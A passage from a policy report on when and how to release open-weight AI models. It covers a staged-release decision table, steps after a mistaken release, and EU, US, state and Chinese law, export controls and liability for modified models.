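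Restricting the model for that long would also have had drawbacks. Hugging Face had shown in July that an open-weight model can be very useful to a company under attack, and Z.ai argued that small security teams should not have to depend on a few closed suppliers. Z.ai could provide some of this help without releasing the weights. It was offering to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and a WIRED article reposted by traeai describes OpenVuln, its service for scanning code with GLM-5.3. But many foreign companies would not send private code to a Chinese service, so their only practical way to use the model was to run the weights themselves.

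A better plan would have kept the hold and the partners but tied publication to events rather than a date. Z.ai could have waited until the makers of the most important software had fixed the serious flaws its partners had found, with a limit of perhaps three months in case a competitor published first. It could also have held back Flash until after testing what an attacker could do with it. On the evidence available in August, the model belonged in the yellow zone, and little changed over the next two weeks to move it into the green zone.

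### Matching the findings to a form of release

The table combines the results of the earlier steps. It assumes that skilled testers have examined a modified copy of the model, and that estimates of benefits exclude what people could get without the weights. If several rows apply, the decision should follow the most restrictive one, because a model that is safe in biology can still be dangerous in hacking.

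| What the earlier steps found | Form of release | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Even a modified copy has no dangerous ability, or adds almost nothing to existing open models | Publish the weights, with data and code where possible | A new test finds a dangerous ability, or the total risk from successive releases reaches its limit |
| The model adds a moderate hacking ability, and most defenders can make repairs within weeks | Give defenders early access, then publish once the main repairs are in place | Slow repairs justify a longer hold. An equally capable open model justifies a shorter one |
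| The model adds a large hacking ability, and many exposed systems will take months or years to repair | Offer a monitored service, with fuller access for vetted defenders. Review the decision every few months | Repairs spread, or competitors' weights make the restriction pointless |
| The model could help trained people cause mass deaths, and no quick defence exists | Keep the weights closed and offer structured access to approved scientists. Publish a separate version only if data filtering has made it safe | Skilled attackers fail to restore the ability, or good trials show that the help makes no practical difference |
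| Most of the scientific benefit comes from a small group, and a leak would be tolerable | Offer controlled download | Qualified researchers can't get access, or the weights leak |
| The evidence is unclear, and a planned test could settle the question | Delay for the length of the test | The result arrives, or no further test is likely to change the decision |

In both the third and fourth rows, the developer keeps the weights closed, but for different reasons. Restricting a hacking model gives defenders time, and the restriction loses most of its value once they have used that time or another developer has published a similar model. A restriction on a model that helps people make biological weapons may have to last for years. A competitor's release would weaken the case for that restriction, but each extra model could still give attackers a better or cheaper tool.

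Before delaying or restricting a release, the developer should record what question it wants to answer, who gets access in the meantime, which result would lead it to publish the model and which would prevent publication, and when it will decide. Ideally, someone outside the company would hold a copy of this record. Otherwise the developer can always find a reason to publish on the planned date, or to keep a profitable model closed after the danger has passed.

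### After a mistaken release

A developer may discover days or months after publishing a model that it is more dangerous than the tests suggested. Several useful steps are still possible, but Tse and colleagues write that the response then has to shift to the people and organisations around the model.

The most urgent step is to warn defenders. If the model can exploit a particular program, the developer should privately give its maintainers enough detail to reproduce the problem and any spare computing power they need to find related flaws. The developer should also tell governments and the hosts of large services. A detailed public warning can wait for a patch, since it would also show attackers what to try.

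The developer can also ask hosting sites to remove the official files and the most dangerous modified copies. People who already have the files can still use them, but the model becomes harder for others to find. Sites may have trouble recognising copies, because people upload them under new names and often without the original restrictions on use. Researchers have developed ways to infer which base model a copy came from, and to hide identifying marks in the weights so that modified copies can be recognised, but attackers can defeat both methods with some effort.

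Companies that rent out computing power or run open models for customers have more influence over the largest open models than over small ones. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and running it locally takes at least 217 GB, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so most people will use a copy that someone else runs. The companies running those copies can verify customers, watch for attacks and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model would. People can avoid these controls with small models by running them at home.

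The developer can also look for signs of how people are misusing the private copies. It cannot see those copies, but attackers may try the same tricks on its hosted service, and other companies may notice similar attacks. Tse and colleagues recommend shared systems for early warnings and incident reports. Such reports would also help with the next release decision, because there is little evidence on what attackers do with open models.

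Legal threats are less effective. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta's license prohibited military use of its models, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used them. A developer can enforce a license against a known company that wants to stay in business, but seldom against an anonymous criminal or a foreign army.

A Lawfare commentary goes further and calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a world where anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 at home, mainly by tightening security in public agencies and private companies. This is good advice after a mistaken release, and much of the work would be worth doing anyway. It is a weaker argument against delaying a release, because a delay gives organizations more time to improve their security. The advice also applies less well to biology, where the equivalent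 measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA and expanding the capacity to make vaccines.

Finally, a developer that regrets a release still controls what it publishes next. Further training of weights that were already public made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking, so the methods and practice tasks behind such an improvement can be as sensitive as a new model. The developer should keep those private, and should not publish a stronger model until it understands why its tests missed the danger.

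## What laws and governments require

As of early December 2026, neither EU law nor American federal law forbids companies from publishing the weights of general-purpose models, and the Chinese government encourages them to do so. But the EU and several American states require developers of the largest models to assess or disclose catastrophic risks, and members of Congress have proposed letting the government block a release.

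### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 gives these companies four duties:

1. Keep technical documents on how they trained and tested the model, and show them to regulators on request.
2. Give businesses that build on the model the information they need.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
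4. Publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, they have to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licenses that forbid commercial use or set extra conditions for very large users. GLM-5.3's license might not qualify because it requires a security review from some very large companies.

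The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning models that rival the most advanced ones in ability and could cause large-scale harm. Publishing a model gives outsiders much of the information that the first two duties are meant to provide, but it does not stop an attacker from using the model. Developers of models with systemic risk must therefore test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, whether or not they plan to publish.

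The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate a model's training calculations is to multiply six by the number of parameters active for each token and by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold, although DeepSeek-V3 beat it on many benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the model and show that it poses systemic risk.

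The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that limit, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office when it releases the model. Several provisions matter especially for open weights:

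- Testers should try to get as much out of the model as realistic attackers could, which amounts to a worst-case test.
- Safeguards should withstand fine-tuning attacks as well as jailbreaks, taking into account how the company will distribute the model.
- One of the listed safeguards is staged access, which can include not publishing the weights at first.
- The duty to protect weights from theft ends when the company publishes them. It does not apply at all to a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

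A strict reading of the second provision could block the release of any open-weight model that would be dangerous after modification, because Casper and colleagues found no safeguard that survives enough further training. A more lenient reading would let a company publish a model if even a modified copy stayed within the company's risk limit. The lenient reading fits the rest of the Code better, because the Code's standard is the risk that remains, rather than how well each safeguard works alone.

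OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but it did not propose changing any of these dates.

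The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, but the order would not affect copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

### American policy from 2024 to the proposed ban

The US government first studied the question in detail in 2024. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It judged open models by their marginal risk and recommended that the government collect evidence about new models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict releases if a model crossed one.

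President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open models, describing them as valuable to start-ups, researchers and firms with sensitive data, and as a way to spread American technology and values abroad. Like NTIA, it left the decision to publish with the developer. It also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so part of the monitoring continued after the change of government. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments promoting open AI, including the US government, have left its risks largely unaddressed.

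In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, US officials began to discuss restrictions. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and "Entity List designations" were possible. Because the officials' stated complaint was theft of American technology rather than danger to the public, a ban on those grounds would cover a Chinese model even if it were harmless and would not restrict dangerous American models.

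Officials and commentators have used the word "ban" for several measures that would have very different effects:

| Measure | Whom it would bind | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List | American suppliers, who would need a license to sell it chips and other controlled goods | Americans could still download its models |
| Financial sanctions | Americans who do business with the developer | Copies on other companies' servers could keep circulating |
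| A ban on using the models in business | American companies | Criminals, and anyone abroad, could still use them |
| Liability for hosting the models, an idea that Lawfare mentions | Cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face | People could download the models from foreign sites |

The third measure has a precedent in the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That software needed constant updates from its maker, so the ban soon made it useless, whereas a downloaded model works without further contact with its developer.

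Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed a ban partly because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. His point applies to all four measures as ways of preventing misuse, because they would mostly affect law-abiding users, such as the Hugging Face staff who used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in. The first measure could still slow the next Chinese model by limiting its developer's supply of chips.

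By November the ban was still hypothetical. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asked what a ban would look like and whether the government could carry it out.

### California, New York and Illinois

States acted before Congress did. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

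California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A developer also has to publish a report on a model before or when releasing it. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

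SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which fits an open release. Developers don't need the state's permission to deploy, so a large developer could lawfully publish a dangerous model if it disclosed its risk assessment honestly and followed its own framework.

The law also sets a baseline for marginal risk. A developer can disregard the danger from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the source is something other than an AI model. A textbook counts, but a competitor's open-weight model does not, so developers can't justify a new release by showing that earlier models already provide the same information.

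Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Before signing, she agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. How strict such laws are in practice will depend on how officials apply them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI policy across the United States and abroad.

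### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe no special treatment for open weights in any of the bills, so the last column of the table gives this report's inference about what the general rules would mean for an open release.

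| Bill | Who would test the model | What the government could do | What it would mean for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | The developer could publish unless the government stepped in |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Refuse a license | The developer would need approval first |
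| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the company | Set safety standards, block a release, and halt a model in an emergency | The government would test the model before the company even used it internally |

A power to block models is much less effective once the weights are public, because an order could not reach private copies. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For open weights, MONITOR's approval before release would give more protection than this emergency power.

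Requiring approval before release raises a free-speech problem in the United States, where courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software. People write source code partly to explain ideas to each other, but nobody reads model weights that way, so the same protection may not apply. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. In a 1965 case about film licensing, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Similar rules would help developers of open models, since officials can block a release by never answering a request.

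Timing is a weakness of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, they would match the best closed models from the day the bill passed within four to seven months. Most of the bill's rules would begin to apply about a year after that.

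### China

Because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, Beijing's policy may affect their availability more than any American law. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing, but he also called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. China's main regulation on generative AI likewise puts equal emphasis on development and security. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading Xi's remarks on open source as unconditional support.

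The regulation mostly governs services for the public inside China, which must meet strict rules on political content. Publishing weights for anyone to download is a different activity, and officials have allowed it. Webster sees several reasons for this. Open models spread the use of Chinese technology around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on American competitors' prices. They also help start-ups that lack the chips to serve many users themselves.

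Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop the releases if it wanted to, by law or by other means, and considers two possible triggers:

- Dissidents might use open models to organise against the Communist Party. Webster thinks this is unlikely to prompt a crackdown, because people in China have to verify their identity to go online and the state watches the platforms that reach large audiences. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.
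- Attackers might use open models against Chinese targets. Webster considers this entirely possible as a trigger, though it evidently had not happened by August.

The Chinese government has since let Z.ai and Moonshot publish GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are much better at hacking than the models Webster discussed. But it could quickly stop allowing such releases after a serious attack on a Chinese hospital or power grid.

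Uren reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open weights. It already keeps a list of technologies that companies need permission to export, and in 2020 it added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses. Adding model weights would slow the spread of open models more than an American ban would, because it would restrict the developers before they published.

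### Export controls

The United States uses export controls, which restrict what people may send abroad, mainly for weapons and technology with military uses. These controls generally do not cover information and software that anyone can get freely, so publishing a model's weights without restrictions usually exempts them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it left out published ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

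Congress or the Commerce Department could impose export controls on open models, but these would be hard to enforce on files that anyone can download. According to a commentary on Just Security, controls would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access, while doing little about misuse inside the United States. An approved user could also share the files with others, and American rules have little effect on weights that a Chinese company publishes from China.

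Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The most promising chokepoints come before a model is published. A government can control exports of the chips and equipment needed to train a model and require a license before a company sends unpublished weights abroad. It can also try to limit distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs, although Uren cites two specialists who doubt that distillation explains how good Kimi K3 is.

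Governments can also restrict access through the services that run models for customers, as the US government tried to do in June 2026. Khawam describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a license to give any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards.

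The order was badly designed because it shut out American customers along with the foreigners it was aimed at. But it showed that a government can stop a closed model worldwide within days.

### Foreign developers and compliance costs

Critics of regulation often object that a national rule does not bind foreign developers. If Congress required a license to publish weights, American companies would have to wait while Chinese companies kept publishing, and the rule might even strengthen the Chinese companies. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that a US ban on open weights would give Chinese companies the global market and leave the world with less safe models. Another commentary on Just Security makes a similar case.

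The objection is strong against a ban but weaker against a testing requirement. Amodei wants the government to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues that Chinese models should face the same mandatory tests as any others. American developers would lose little of the market if the test took a few weeks. The requirement would mainly affect American companies at the frontier, where the strongest closed models are American. Publishing one of those models would advance open capabilities by months.

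Governments can also test foreign models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Defenders can learn from the results what to prepare for, and hosting companies and business users gain a reason to refuse a dangerous model, though such tests can't stop a foreign release.

A government that wants to bind foreign developers themselves needs cooperation from the developers' own government. Hedlin thinks the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both had frontier open-weight models, because both would be giving something up. If only China had them, an American proposal could look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. This is plausible, but Hedlin's plan also calls for tens of billions of dollars in public money for American open models. The plan would reduce danger only if those models were safer than the Chinese ones.

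The other main objection is that compliance costs favour large closed companies. If an assessment cost $5 million, it would take 0.025% of annual revenue at a company earning $20 billion a year, but a fifth of the budget at a start-up with $25 million. Open developers earn less from each user, and Hedlin notes that some already struggle to raise money.

Legislators usually exempt small companies. The original version of the FRONTIER Act set lighter duties for smaller developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and California's revenue threshold works similarly. But a small company can make a dangerous model, especially in biology, where useful models need far less computing power than the largest chatbots. It would be better to base testing requirements on what a model can do, and to have a government centre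 run or pay for the test when the developer can't afford it.

Some duties would also harm open developers no matter how much money they had. Requiring every developer to monitor its users or be able to shut its model down would amount to a ban on open weights, but requiring a worst-case test before release would not. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that open models should still have to meet requirements to reduce risk. Those requirements would be fair only if an open developer could meet them before publishing its model.

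### Who is liable for a modified model

Suppose a gang downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital. The gang is guilty of a crime and owes the hospital compensation, but the police may never find its members. The hospital might then sue the developer, whoever published the modified copy, or a company that hosted that copy.

If a gang used an openly released model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued the developer, the case would mostly depend on state negligence law, because no American federal law settles who would have to pay. The hospital would need to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. The developer would argue that the gang's deliberate crime was the real cause. Courts give that defence less weight when the crime was foreseeable, and developers know that people quickly remove the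 safeguards from popular models. A disclaimer in the model's license would help the developer against its users but probably not against the hospital, which never agreed to it.

A worst-case test would be important evidence in such a case. A developer whose test found little danger could use it to show that it had taken care. A developer that found serious danger and released the model anyway would have a much weaker defense, and one that avoided testing would have to explain why.

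Laws and proposals also differ on when a person who changes a model becomes responsible for it:

- Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties under the AI Act only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models would fall short of that by a factor of about 600.
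- California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have kept the original developer responsible for modified copies until someone spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning.
- Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has drafted a model law under which anyone who fine-tunes a model counts as the developer of the new version.

Ball's rule is the simplest and the most favourable to open release, because a developer would not have to answer for changes it can't see. But it could leave victims with a claim only against someone anonymous. SB 1047 would have given developers a strong reason to test what attackers could do with their weights, but it would also have made them answer for strangers' work. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. That fits an AI agent that breaks into a company by accident better than it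 fits the gang's attack, which the gang intended.

EU countries must apply a new product liability law to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. The law exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a company that gives away the weights to attract paying customers would. A hospital could not use this law to recover its own losses, because the law covers only harm to individuals, but an injured patient might be able to claim.

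Lawmakers could clarify the law with a safe harbor, a rule that protects a developer from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes one for open weights. Reasonable conditions would include a worst-case test by outsiders, publication of the results and prompt warnings to defenders. The protection should not cover a developer that hid a dangerous result.

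Companies that run models for others are easier to hold responsible than anonymous users. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers abandon export controls that don't work and focus on firms that provide access to models. Making these firms liable for every misuse would push them to drop open models. A narrower rule could avoid this by holding them responsible only if they ignored clear signs of an attack or knowingly offered a copy built to cause harm.
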